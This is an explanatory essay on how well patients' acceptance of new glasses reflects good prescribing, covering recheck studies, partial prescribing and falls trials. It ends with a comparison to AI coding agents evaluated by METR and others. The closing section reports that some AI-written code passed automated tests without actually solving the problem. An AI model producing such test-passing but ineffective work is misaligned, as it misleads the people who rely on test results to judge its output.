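Prescribers order lenses before they know how easy the patient will find them after three weeks. Huang and Chen (2026), in *Development and preliminary psychometric evaluation of a spectacle trial-wear questionnaire*, tried to get an earlier indication. At an eye hospital in Wenzhou, China, patients wore their final prescription for about 20 minutes while they walked along a corridor, went up and down stairs, and looked at near and far targets in brighter and dimmer areas. They then scored nine statements from 1 to 5 about clarity, comfort and how well they coped with their surroundings, including whether the view stayed stable when they moved their heads and whether they could see the steps clearly.

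A month later, 98 people aged 18 to 35 rated their satisfaction with the finished glasses from 1 to 5. Their average questionnaire score correlated with their satisfaction at 0.753. The three statements about comfort predicted satisfaction slightly better than the three about clarity (0.654 against 0.616), but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Huang and Chen counted the 49 people who gave a 4 or 5 as satisfied and the other 49 as not satisfied. The cut-off that best separated the two groups was an average score of 4.22. It classified 75 of the 98 people correctly, while guessing "satisfied" for everyone would have been right for 49. Huang and Chen chose this cut-off using the same 98 people, so it would probably do worse with new patients, and they advise against using it in clinics yet.

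The correlation may also overstate how well the trial predicts satisfaction. The 98 people were a convenience sample of the 393 who completed the questionnaire, and included only those who had obtained their glasses and whom the researchers could reach. Some people give high marks to everything, which would raise both scores. If the prescriber changed a lens during the trial, the questionnaire covered only the final version. The study therefore shows how people felt about lenses that had already passed one check, but doesn't show whether the questionnaire would catch a bad prescription.

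A short trial can reveal immediate dizziness, swim, double vision or trouble on stairs, but it is worse at showing which of these will fade. In the five-hour experiment, about three-quarters of the shape distortion remained at the end. A patient who walks around for 20 minutes therefore experiences nearly all of it and may reject lenses she would have got used to.

A short trial can also miss differences that emerge later. When Benyó and colleagues asked for first impressions, people rated the personalised and standard glasses about the same. After two weeks with each pair, they reported less swaying and greater satisfaction with the personalised pair.

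Huang and Chen excluded anyone over 35 and anyone whose eyes differed by more than 1.00 D in average power. These limits made the results easier to interpret, but they left out many of the people most likely to struggle with new lenses. Participants also didn't try a second prescription, so the study cannot show whether 20 minutes is long enough for a person to tell which of two lenses they would rather keep.

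## Why glasses come back, and how prescribers depart from the measurement

About one eye examination in fifty leads to a recheck. In *Scientific evidence to support the art of prescribing spectacles*, Howell-Duffy (2013) objects to calling these cases "non-tolerances" because the word implies that the lenses were right and the patient failed to tolerate them. Researchers who have reviewed the records mostly blame the lenses, but they had to infer this partly from which glasses finally satisfied the patient.

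### How many people return

Bist and colleagues (2021) pooled earlier studies in a systematic review and found that 2.1% of examinations led to a recheck. They attributed 47.4% of the cases to errors in refraction and 9.7% to failure to adapt. Other causes included poor communication, faults in making or fitting the glasses, and typing mistakes. Beesley, Davey and Elliott (2022), in *What are the causes of non‐tolerance to new spectacles*, found a similar rate of 2.3% at practices in a large British chain. As a share of glasses sold, the rate was 3.9%, because many people don't buy glasses after an examination.

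Recheck rates probably understate how many people are dissatisfied. In the Berkeley trial, 19% of patients said they would not have been happy to pay for the clinician's pair, about five times the share of buyers who went back to the British practices. The Berkeley researchers asked every patient directly, whereas recheck rates count only the customers who make the effort to return. Some unhappy customers instead put up with the glasses, go back to their old pair or try another optometrist.

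### Wrong lenses or failure to adapt

Beesley and colleagues analysed 279 rechecks of patients with an average age of 60. They attributed 200 (71.7%) to an error in measuring the prescription and 42 (15.1%) to a failure to adapt to an accurate one. The other 37 involved the type of lens, eye disease or data-entry mistakes. Measurement errors therefore made up 83% of the 242 cases that concerned the prescription. An earlier British study and an earlier Canadian one found 83% and 85%.

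If these figures are right, most complaints come from people who received the wrong lenses rather than people who rejected the right ones, so better measurement would prevent most returns. But the assessors could not directly observe whether a prescription had been accurate.

Two of the researchers, Beesley and Elliott, judged each case from the records of the old glasses, the rejected glasses, the patient's symptoms with each, the recheck prescription, and any sign that the patient was happy with it. Suppose a patient with −2.00 D glasses receives −2.50 D lenses, complains, and is happy with −2.25 D lenses after a recheck. The record would not show whether the first optometrist measured 0.25 D too much short sight, or the eye needed −2.50 D and the patient could not get used to so large a change.

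Symptoms give some indication of the cause. Steady blur points to a wrong power, and a floor that seems to slope points to trouble adapting. The size of the change at the recheck is less informative. In 86% of the prescription-related cases, the recheck prescription was within 0.50 D of the rejected one. If two optometrists' tests vary as much as MacKenzie found, about 80% of pairs of tests on the same eye would agree that closely. A slightly different result at the recheck is therefore weak evidence that the first was wrong.

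The "error" category also covers more than faulty measurement. *Subjective refraction and prescribing styles used by UK optometrists* (Beesley, Davey and Elliott, 2025) describes the same 83% as errors of "refraction/prescribing". An optometrist might measure an eye correctly but change the glasses unwisely, or prescribe reading glasses that are too strong because nobody asked how far away the patient holds her book. The 2022 analysis includes 27 such reading corrections, 18 of which were extrapolated from six cases that one practice recorded over six months.

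Some failures to adapt may have been counted as errors. Half of the patients complained within a week, before many would have finished adapting. Of the 66 who reported a problem within two days, 70% had a change of cylinder that the assessors thought had contributed, compared with 48% of all patients. Changes of cylinder make shapes look distorted, and some of these early complaints might have faded.

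Even so, the assessors would have had to misclassify 79 of the 200 errors for the two causes to be equally common. Known variation between eye tests also makes their conclusion plausible. With MacKenzie's standard deviation of 0.28 D, about 7% of tests would differ from an eye's average result by more than 0.50 D. That is three times the recheck rate, so measurement errors are common enough to account for most returns.

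Most of the sample came from one practice, Beesley's own, which supplied 199 of the 261 recheck forms, or 76%. The paper gives this share as 41%, which is roughly the proportion of that practice's rechecks for which staff completed a form. To separate the two causes more reliably, several optometrists could test each returning patient without seeing the earlier results. If the average of their results matched the rejected lenses, the original measurement was probably right.

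### Too much plus

The assessors could list several causes for one recheck. Too much plus or too little minus power made up 26% of the prescription-related causes, and the opposite error made up 11%. The imbalance was much greater among patients who complained of blurred distance vision. Of the 67 over 60, 31 had too much plus or too little minus, and 3 had the opposite error. Of the 29 under 50, 17 had too much plus or too little minus, and 3 had the opposite error.

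Accommodation can explain the imbalance in younger patients, who can focus through excess minus but not excess plus. But in patients over 60, both errors should blur distance vision.

The maximum-plus rule could produce the imbalance in older people even if optometrists erred equally often in both directions. For the eye in the earlier example, the rule put the endpoint at −1.75 D, the limit of clear vision. An error of 0.25 D towards plus gives −1.50 D, which blurs the letters, while the same error towards minus gives −2.00 D, which provides the sharpest vision. The usual chart distance of 6 metres adds another 0.17 D of excess plus for distant objects.

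Of the 204 British optometrists who answered the 2025 survey by Beesley and colleagues, 91% said their university had taught them to "push the plus". One question described a 35-year-old who wore +3.00 D glasses, had no trouble seeing at a distance and felt slightly tired when reading. The objective refraction was 0.50 D more positive than the glasses. Of the 164 who answered this question fully, 46 (28%) would have started with that result and prescribed it, and only two of those 46 mentioned a further check.

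These findings are a better argument against ordering the endpoint automatically than against using the rule during the eye test. The rule still keeps young patients from accommodating through too much minus. Complaints may understate that problem, since a student with over-strong minus lenses may get headaches and blame her studies. The recheck figures also don't show how many satisfied patients had too much plus.

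### Prescribing part of the change

An optometrist who distrusts a large change can prescribe only part of it. For each component of the power vector, the rule is:

new = habitual + k(measured − habitual)

With k = 1, the patient receives the full measured prescription, and with k = 0 she keeps her old one. For the short-sighted patient in the first section, the average power was −2.75 D in her old glasses and −3.50 D in the eye test. Her issued prescription used k = 0.5, which gives −2.75 + 0.5 × (−0.75), or about −3.13 D.

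Optometrists have several maxims for choosing k. "If it ain't broke, don't fix it" means k is zero for a patient who sees well and has no complaints. A looser version, "don't fix it much", allows a small change, which Beesley and colleagues define as less than half the measured change. A third version applies the maxim only to the distance at which the patient sees well.

One example is a 55-year-old who has trouble only with reading and whose glasses have +1.00 D distance lenses with a +2.00 D reading addition. The eye test gives +1.50 D for distance and the same addition. Under the strict maxim, the optometrist would leave the distance lens at +1.00 D and raise the addition to +2.50 D. Under the looser one, the optometrist would prescribe +1.25 D with an addition of +2.25 D. All three options give a total of +3.50 D for reading, but they change the distance lens by different amounts.

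The usual reason for partial prescribing is that smaller changes are easier to get used to. It can also reduce measurement error. If the old glasses were right when the patient got them, they are evidence about what her eyes need now. Suppose her eyes' true change since then comes from a distribution centred on zero with standard deviation s, and the eye test has an error with standard deviation e. If both are normally distributed, the best estimate of the true change is the measured change multiplied by:

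k = s² / (s² + e²)

When e and s are both 0.28 D, the best k is 0.5, even for someone who could adapt to anything. If the patient has noticed no change in her vision, s is probably smaller. At the same e, the best k is about 0.2 when s is 0.15 D and about 0.8 when s is 0.50 D. Partial prescribing could therefore prevent complaints even if faulty measurements cause most of them.

Partial prescribing is more common among experienced optometrists. Howell-Duffy asked 592 British optometrists what they would prescribe for five invented patients. Between 16% and 59% chose a partial prescription, depending on the patient. The odds of doing so rose by 34% for every ten years since qualification, which makes them 3.2 times higher after 40 years. The thesis describes this as "three times more likely", but that is true only of the odds. If 20% of new optometrists would prescribe partially, about 45%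 of those with 40 years' experience would.

Howell-Duffy thinks the most likely reason is experience with unhappy patients, and takes the trend as support for the maxims. But that experience is one-sided. A patient who can't get used to a large change may come back to complain, while a patient who would have enjoyed sharper lenses never finds out. Optometrists could therefore learn to be cautious even if caution didn't help their patients on average.

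Optometrists' choices also depended on how the prescription was written. Only 16% prescribed part of the change for an invented patient whose cylinder axis had turned by 40°, compared with 59% for one whose cylinder had strengthened by 2.00 D. The two changes were similar in size when expressed as power vectors, at about 1.55 and 1.80 D.

### The Berkeley algorithm

The 1996 Berkeley trial used partial prescribing for its machine-made glasses. Its first author, Bullimore (1998), set out the rules in a patent, *Apparatus and method for improving the operation of an autorefractor*. k depends on age and on the direction of the change. Between ages 20 and 45, it changes linearly with age from one column's value to the other's.

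| Change from the old glasses to the machine reading | k at 20 or under | k at 45 or over |
|---|---|---|
| M: more short-sighted | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| M: less short-sighted | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| M: more long-sighted | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| M: less long-sighted | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| J0 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| J45 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Oblique astigmatism, J45, gets the lowest cylinder weight in older people because oblique cylinders make upright lines lean. Later recheck data give this some support. Beesley and colleagues found oblique changes in 42% of patients whose cylinder changes seemed to cause trouble, although only about 20% of astigmatism is oblique.

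A simple case shows how the cylinder rule works. A 50-year-old has never worn glasses, and the machine measures 0.00 / −1.00 × 45. Her M is −0.50 D, her J0 is zero and her J45 is +0.50 D. If M stays as measured, only J45 changes:

J45 = 0 + 0.5 × (0.50 − 0) = +0.25 D

The new cylinder is −2 × √(0² + 0.25²), or −0.50 D. The sphere is M minus half the cylinder, or −0.50 + 0.25 = −0.25 D. The prescription becomes −0.25 / −0.50 × 45, which corrects half of the astigmatism. By the formula for a lens 10 mm from the eye, it also reduces the lean of upright lines from about 0.29° to 0.15°.

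The sphere has to change too. If the optometrist halved the cylinder but left the sphere at 0.00, M would be −0.25 D and the lens would have 0.25 D too much plus. This is a common mistake. Of the optometrists who chose a partial prescription for the invented patient whose cylinder had strengthened, 78% did not keep M at its measured value.

The patent's full rules weaken this prescription further. They reduce the patient's M by a quarter because she measures as more short-sighted than her current correction, which is zero, and reduce her cylinder by another quarter because she is a first-time wearer. The result is about −0.19 / −0.38 × 45 before rounding.

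Bullimore and other Berkeley clinicians chose the weights using clinical judgement, and some of the weights reflect distrust of the machine more than concern about adaptation. If a reading suggests that a 20-year-old has become less short-sighted, the algorithm discards most of the change because the reading is probably wrong. For people aged 45 and over, it applies every change towards plus in full. That looks risky because, in the British rechecks, too much plus caused far more distance blur in the over-60s than too much minus.

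The trial could not test the weights because nobody wore glasses made to the unadjusted readings. The strongest cylinder adjustments would also have made little difference to most of its patients. Few were 45 or over, and *‘Ease of adaptation’ predicts preferred spectacle prescriptions better than visual acuity* reports a median J45 size of 0.06 D across the whole group.

### What the maxims would save and what they would cost

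Beesley and colleagues estimate that the maxims could have prevented a third of all rechecks. About the same share of patients, 96 of 279, had reported no symptoms with their old glasses. Another 17 had complained only about near vision, then had trouble seeing at a distance after the optometrist changed their distance lenses.

The outcomes for these 113 patients support a smaller estimate. At the recheck, 14 went back to their old prescription and 41 got one closer to it than to the rejected prescription. Those 55 make up 20% of all the rechecks. Practice staff later reached 31 of them, and 30 said they were happy. The other 58 patients kept more than half of the change, and 30 of the 37 whom staff reached were happy. Some of those 58 might have been equally happy with their old lenses, but they accepted most of the change, which suggests that others benefited from it.

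Howell-Duffy made similar estimates from 318 rechecks at a Canadian university clinic. In 22% of them, a patient without symptoms had received changed lenses and then gone back to lenses within 0.25 D of the old average power. A looser limit of 0.75 D raised the share to 32%, and including people who had complained about only one distance raised it to 42%. The optometrist had left the prescription of a patient without symptoms essentially unchanged in only 4% of the rechecks.

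Howell-Duffy reads that 4% as further evidence for the maxim, but it could also be low because few such patients bought new glasses with an unchanged prescription. Both studies examined only people who came back, so they do not show how many patients without symptoms were given a changed prescription and liked it.

The missing number could be large. At a recheck rate of 2.3%, 1,000 examinations lead to 23 rechecks, about 8 of them for patients who had no symptoms beforehand. If 200 of the 1,000 were symptom-free patients who received changed lenses, following the strict maxim would have spared 8 people a return visit but kept the other 192 from getting their new prescription. Whether that would have been better overall depends on how much the 192 gained from the new lenses, which neither study measured. Researchers could measure this by giving similar patients a full and a partial prescription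 to wear in turn, without telling them which is which.

One drawback of a partial prescription would be less sharp vision. Beesley and Elliott, in the trade magazine Optician (2022), use a rule of thumb that 0.25 D of uncorrected short sight reduces acuity by about one line on the chart. By that rule, the patient in the first section, whose partial prescription left 0.37 D uncorrected, would lose about a line and a half. The rule may overstate the loss from such small errors, since an error of 0.25 D did not significantly change acuity in Miller's study. But partly correcting growing short sight still leaves too little minus, which can cause the distance blur that brings many people back.

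The effect also builds up over repeated visits. Suppose a patient becomes 0.25 D more short-sighted between examinations. If her optometrist always moves the prescription halfway from her current glasses to the new measurement, her new glasses will eventually be 0.25 D too weak when she collects them and 0.50 D too weak by the next examination. If the optometrist leaves the prescription alone each time, the shortfall reaches 1.00 D after four intervals. She then faces a much larger change, which will be harder to get used to if she is older.

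*Non-tolerances and the science of prescribing spectacles* (2015), a review in the College of Optometrists' journal, concludes that partial prescribing probably reduces dizziness and falls in frail patients. Beesley and Elliott cite evidence that prescription changes of more than 0.75 D raise older people's rate of falls by about half. Howell-Duffy looked for a similar effect in data from patients after cataract surgery, but the sample was too small to give a clear answer.

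## Glasses that people accept but that serve them badly

Wearers can judge their glasses only by what they notice. Most people notice blurred print or a floor that seems to slope, but a driver may never realise how late she saw a pedestrian. Acceptance is therefore a better guide to comfort than to safety, and comfort is not always the main purpose of a prescription.

### Drivers and young children

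British drivers need an acuity of at least 6/12 (0.3 logMAR), with glasses if necessary. Many drivers who fail such standards may only need the right lenses. *Evaluation of Functional Impacts of Vision Impairment* (Wood, Black and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which uncorrected refractive error was the cause for 80% of the drivers whose sight was below the legal limit. We can't tell from that figure how many of them thought they saw well enough, but blur is easy to overlook while driving. In simulators and on closed circuits, people steered and kept to their lane normally even through heavy blur, but they recognised fewer signs and hazards. Wood and colleagues exclude drivers' own accounts from their review because these are a poor guide to how people drive and how often they crash.

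Blur of only 0.50 D made it harder for drivers to recognise pedestrians at night. As a rule of thumb, a person loses one line on the chart for every 0.25 D of uncorrected short sight, so a driver who normally scores 0.0 would score 0.2 with 0.50 D of blur and could still drive legally. Nobody has measured whether blur causes more crashes on real roads, so the danger to drivers who are happy with their glasses, and to the people around them, is inferred from these tests.

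A young child may need glasses without noticing a problem. If one eye is much more long-sighted than the other, her brain may rely on the clearer eye and fail to develop sharp vision in the blurred one, a condition called amblyopia. With both eyes open, she sees well with or without glasses, so she has little reason to wear them. Treatment works best in early childhood, and waiting until she wants glasses could leave her with poor vision in that eye that later lenses cannot correct.

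Many children don't wear the glasses they have. *Compliance to spectacle use in children with refractive errors* (Dhirar, Dudeja and colleagues, 2020) pooled 20 studies and found that 40% of children wore their glasses regularly, though individual studies ranged from 10% to 79%. Most of the children were schoolchildren with ordinary refractive errors, so the figure does not show how many were risking amblyopia. Headaches and visual problems accounted for about 5% of non-wear, while broken, lost or forgotten glasses accounted for 23%. Other children disliked wearing glasses, were teased or had parents who disapproved. A more accurate prescription would not have helped most of the children who didn't wear their glasses.

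### When patients and assessors disagree

The British recheck study includes patients who were happy with an outcome that experts thought poor. Beesley and colleagues judged 96 of the 242 prescription-related rechecks unsatisfactory. In 47 of these, the new prescription did not address the patient's complaint, and in 26 it solved one problem but probably caused another. Staff telephoned the patients after they had collected their remade glasses and reached 44 of the 96, of whom 29 said they were happy.

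All 15 patients who said they were unhappy had received rechecks that the assessors judged unsatisfactory. This supports the assessors' judgments less than it appears to, because most of the agreement follows from how they defined the rating. Of the 15 patients, 12 had needed a second recheck or a refund, and the assessors counted either one as grounds for an unsatisfactory rating.

There are also reasons to doubt the patients' answers. Staff made courtesy calls with no set questions only 10 to 14 days after the patients collected their glasses, and some people may have been too polite to complain. But the assessors' judgments can be doubted too. They never examined the patients, and an optometrist who skips tests can still prescribe a good lens. The records were also thin. At the practice that supplied most of the cases, 28% of the records gave no acuity for either the unaided eye or the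 old glasses at either visit.

The patients were probably better at judging whether their symptoms had gone, and the assessors were probably better at judging whether the optometrist had looked for the cause, so both could be right about the same case. For example, some optometrists cured a patient's blur but added a prism, which shifts the image sideways or up and down, without any sign that the patient needed one. The patient might be pleased to see more clearly and not know about the prism. Researchers could settle more of these cases by testing each eye in the new glasses and letting the patient compare the glasses with the prescription the assessors would have chosen.

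### The Sydney falls trial

Eye care can also carry a risk that neither the patient nor the optometrist sees at the time. Cumming, Ivers and colleagues (2007), in *Improving vision to prevent falls in frail older people*, recruited 616 people in Sydney with an average age of 81, mainly from outpatient services for older people. They randomly assigned half to an eye examination and any treatment it led to, while the control group received its usual care. The optometrist arranged new glasses for 92 people and referred 24 for a home visit by an occupational therapist, 17 for glaucoma care and 15 for cataract surgery. Participants reported their falls on monthly postcards for a year.

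| | Examination and treatment | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| People who fell at least once | 65% | 50% |
| Total falls | 758 | 516 |
| Fractures | 31 | 18 |

The rate of falls was 1.57 times as high in the treatment group, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.20 to 2.05. The difference in fractures could be due to chance.

The treatment group did not end up with better sight. *Vision screening for frail older people* (Ivers, Swamy and colleagues, 2009) reports that average acuity after a year was 0.27 logMAR in the treatment group and 0.25 in the control group, and that vision-related quality of life was also similar. The optometrist Susan Leat pointed out in a 2014 talk, reported in Optometry Times' *Optometry’s role in preventing falls in elderly patients*, that 72% of the control group also saw an eye specialist during the trial. That may explain why the two groups saw equally well, but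 not why the treatment group fell more.

Cumming and colleagues suggested that the extra falls happened either because people needed more time to get used to their new glasses or because they saw better and took more risks. The acuity results count against the second explanation, although they don't rule out an early improvement that had disappeared by the end of the year. The first explanation has more support. Leat noted that the extra falls came in the first six months, and *The importance of vision in preventing falls* (Elliott, Wood and Black, 2020) reports that 74% of the people whose prescriptions changed a lot fell at least once, compared with 53% of those with smaller changes. But the trial did not assign the size of the change at random, and people whose eyes had changed a lot may have been frailer to begin with.

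A change in magnification could cause falls even if the lenses are accurate. Elliott and his colleagues explain that until older people adapt to stronger plus lenses, a step looks too close, and they often put a foot down with the heel over its edge. With stronger minus lenses, the step looks too far away, and they barely clear the edge.

New glasses are unlikely to account for the whole difference between the groups. About 200 of the roughly 308 people in the treatment group fell. If between 53% and 74% of the 92 people with new glasses fell, then between 61% and 70% of the people without an order for new glasses fell too. Even the lower figure is well above the control group's 50%. Chance, the other treatments or more diligent reporting of falls may have contributed. Beesley and Elliott's figure of about 50% more falls after prescription changes of more than 0.75 D may also come from this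 trial. If so, it is misleading, because the ratio of 1.57 compares the whole treatment group with the control group, regardless of how much each person's prescription changed.

Later research has not settled whether new glasses cause falls. *Effect on falls of providing single lens distance vision glasses* (Haran, Cameron and colleagues, 2010) studied 606 older Australians who wore bifocals or other lenses with a reading portion, which blurs the ground ahead. Half received an extra pair of distance-only glasses for walking outdoors. They fell 8% less often than the other half, a difference that could easily be chance. Among people who often went out, those given the extra pair fell 40% less often, but among people who seldom went out, those given the extra pair had 56% more falls outside the home. Most of the new glasses had the same distance power as the old ones, so this trial is a poor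 test of whether people fall while adapting to a new power.

Clemson, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Environmental interventions for preventing falls in older people living in the community*, pooled three trials of vision improvement and got a confidence interval from 16% fewer falls to 50% more. Treating poor sight can help in some cases, though. *Visual Assessment in Elderly Inpatients Following a Fall* cites research in which prompt cataract surgery on the first eye reduced older women's falls by 34%.

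Huang, Qureshi and Hamedani (2026) followed 6,327 older Americans in *Dynamic trajectories in visual function and fall risk in older adults*. People whose distance acuity worsened by more than a line over a year had 44% higher odds of reporting at the next interview that they had fallen in the past year. Those whose acuity improved by more than a line were no less likely to fall than those whose sight was stable. But many of the improvements may not have been real. If this test varies as much as the letter chart that older people read twice in an earlier study, about 13% of people would appear to improve by more than a line by chance, compared with the 19.5% who did in the American data.

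The main outcomes of the Sydney trial did not include whether people liked or wore their new glasses, so the trial is not direct evidence that people who were happy with their glasses were harmed. But if the glasses did cause falls, asking the wearers would probably not have revealed it. Suppose treatment raised the share of people who fell from 50% to 65%. More than three-quarters of those who fell would have fallen anyway. None of them could tell whether the treatment was to blame, so only a comparison between groups can detect this kind of harm.

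### People who stop wearing their glasses

Return rates also miss people who give up on their glasses without complaining. Haran and colleagues admitted only people who said they were "quite or very confident" that they could follow the advice about the extra pair. Another 357 withdrew before joining, some because switching between two pairs seemed too much effort. Yet 32% of those assigned to receive the extra pair followed the advice for three months or less, and only 41% did so for ten months or more. The researchers learned this by asking every month, but a shop that only counted returns might have recorded nearly all of these glasses as successes.

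People probably abandon ordinary glasses less often than an extra pair, because switching between pairs is a nuisance. Giving up the extra pair may not have harmed these participants, since the rate of falls did not differ significantly between those who used it most and those who used it least. But their early confidence was a poor predictor of what they would do.

A shop can also lower its return rate without improving any glasses, for example by charging for rechecks. It would learn more by asking every customer after a month or two whether they still wear the glasses, and for what. People might exaggerate, but the children's studies suggest that their answers could still be useful. Investigators who visited unannounced counted about 39% of children as wearing their glasses, and those who relied on interviews counted 43%. The two groups of investigators studied different children, though,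 and some of those who visited unannounced counted glasses in a school bag as worn.

### Three roles for acceptance

Acceptance can be the goal, evidence that the goal has been met, or a condition without which the glasses achieve nothing.

Treating acceptance as the goal respects an adult's right to decide what her glasses are for. Someone who has been short-sighted all her life may want to stay that way after cataract surgery so she can keep reading without glasses. Elliott and his co-authors advise optometrists to involve patients in this decision. No measurement could show that her choice is wrong, because it depends on whether she would rather read or see across the street without glasses. The same is true of someone who gives up a letter or two of acuity for lenses that are easier to get used to.

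Frail patients have this right too, even when a new prescription might make them more likely to fall. In *Eye care practitioners and falls prevention for older adults* (Chen, Alam and colleagues, 2025), a panel of optometrists were willing to prescribe a large change if the patient shared in the decision, and said they would discuss the risk first. That discussion matters because patients who agree to new lenses haven't agreed to a risk that nobody mentioned. In the British recheck study, 56 patients had large changes of prescription, but only 21 of them had a recorded warning from the first examination.

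Acceptance is good evidence when the wearer can feel the result. If one of the 29 happy patients says her headaches have stopped, her report is better evidence than an assessor's reading of the file. Acceptance is weak evidence about falls or driving at night, and it can favour the wrong lens, as when a young person likes the crispness of excess minus power. A clinic that uses acceptance as evidence should let better evidence override it.

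When a child is at risk of amblyopia, the clinician wants her weaker eye to develop normal sight. Her opinion of the lenses is almost no guide to whether it will, and her acceptance matters mainly because the lenses can't help unless she wears them. The clinician therefore has good reason to deal with an ugly frame, teasing or a parent's objections before weakening the prescription. A weaker lens makes sense only if the extra time she would wear it makes up for the blur it leaves.

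A driver's glasses also help only if she wears them, but other road users share the risk if she sees badly. She can choose comfort over sharpness when she is the only person affected. If her sight falls below the legal limit, she may not drive, even if she is happy with how she sees.

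## AI outputs that pass the test but are not accepted by users

Code that passes its tests is a close parallel to the machine-measured lens. Programmers check code with automatic tests, which run it and compare the results with the expected ones, and AI developers use such tests to score their models. In open-source projects, anyone can propose a change, called a pull request, but the maintainers decide whether to merge it. They have to read, repair and extend the code afterwards, so they may reject a change even if it works and passes the tests.

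### Test results and maintainers' decisions

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with human judgement. Its *Research Update* (2025) used 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the tests, and 38% of its attempts passed. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions and found none that a project could merge without changes.

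Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, and none of the four was mergeable. This is weak evidence about the true rate, because even if half of all passing submissions were mergeable, a sample of four would include none about one time in sixteen. The faults are more informative. All four submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not do what the task required. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each submission mergeable, about a third of the time the tasks had originally taken.

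In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real software issues. The changes addressed 95 of those issues. METR did not tell the maintainers which changes came from AI. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, the fault that all four passing submissions in the earlier study shared.

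Averaged across five models, the share of changes that passed the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share the maintainers would have merged. METR's figures imply that about 58% passed and the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or roughly 40% of the changes that passed.

METR also estimated how long a task each model could complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person.

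| Model | Changes that passed the tests | Task length judged by tests | Task length judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The task lengths are approximate because most of the benchmark's problems are of similar length. Even so, GPT-5 ranked second by tests but tied for last by the maintainers' judgments. The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for most rejections: the change did not solve the problem, broke other code, or was of poor quality, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 did much worse on quality than the Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than its predecessor, but the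 maintainers also found more cases in which its code passed the tests without solving the problem.

### How often maintainers reject human code

Maintainers can also reject good code, so METR's review also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. That rate is a noise ceiling, like the one that variation between examiners sets for autorefractors. The maintainers rejected about 60% of the AI changes that passed the tests and 32% of the human ones, so roughly half of the AI rejections might have occurred even if humans had written the code.

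METR corrects for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which reduces the average gap from 34.9 to 24.2 points. After this correction, AI changes that passed the tests were accepted nearly 60% as often as human ones. But the sample included only 47 human changes, so the true acceptance rate for human code could be between about 55% and 81%, which would put the corrected figure between 49% and 73%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

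The division also assumes that maintainers never accept bad code. Suppose they accept a share a of good changes and a share b of bad ones, and a share g of the changes are good. Then:

observed acceptance = ga + (1 − g)b

g = (observed acceptance − b) / (a − b)

If maintainers accept 68% of good changes and no bad ones, an observed acceptance rate of 40% implies that about 59% of the changes are good. If they also accept one bad change in ten, the estimate falls to about 52%.

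The comparison also favoured the human code. Each model had one attempt, whereas most human developers revise their work after feedback. A maintainer might have recognised human code that the project had already merged. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and it expects that better instructions could fix many of the faults.

### Newer benchmarks and real projects

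The models and the benchmark in that study are now out of date. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, which means models may have seen its problems or solutions during training.

Cognition, a company that sells coding agents, has tried to build maintainers' standards into a benchmark's score. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark, for which more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks and grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. A solution scores zero if it has any fault that would stop the maintainer from merging it. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Tests check whether the code works, and a language model grades qualities such as readability.

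In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version released in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. These scores are not merge rates. Because a solution can't earn more than full marks, at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's attempts must have met every requirement for merging. Cognition gives no score for human-written code, so the noise ceiling is unknown. It may be well below 100%, since the reference solution for 80% of the tasks differs from the code the project merged.

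Decisions in real projects are also hard to interpret. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) draws on 717 pull requests by AI agents and concludes that the outcome alone is a poor measure of an agent's performance. A maintainer may reject a change for reasons unrelated to the code, or merge one only after people have done much of the work. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined changes that maintainers had labelled as low-quality AI work. The maintainers closed most of them without comment, and for some others the only reason they gave was that the code looked AI-generated.

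Reviewers also hold AI-written code to a different standard. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that 85.4% of survey respondents would accept, without asking for more explanation, a human-written documentation update that had passed automatic checks, compared with 66.9% for an AI-written update. This difference may be reasonable if the person submitting AI-written code is less able to explain or maintain it, but it means that acceptance depends partly on who or what wrote the code, much as patience with new glasses depends partly on trust in the optometrist. METR's study largely avoided this effect by not telling reviewers whether a human or an AI wrote the code.

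### Draft replies to patients

Doctors' correspondence with patients provides both ratings of AI drafts and records of their actual use. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues (2024) asked 16 primary care doctors to judge replies to real patient messages without knowing whether GPT-4 or a health professional had written them. The doctors considered 69% of the AI drafts and 65% of the human replies better than starting from a blank page, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

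Clinical staff used far fewer drafts in their daily work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) tracked 75 health professionals at a large New York health system for ten months. According to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, they started from the draft in 19.4% of the cases where they saw one. The study reports that 80% of messages received no reply. The 19.4% probably covers only the messages staff answered, because otherwise they would have used a draft for nearly every reply they wrote.

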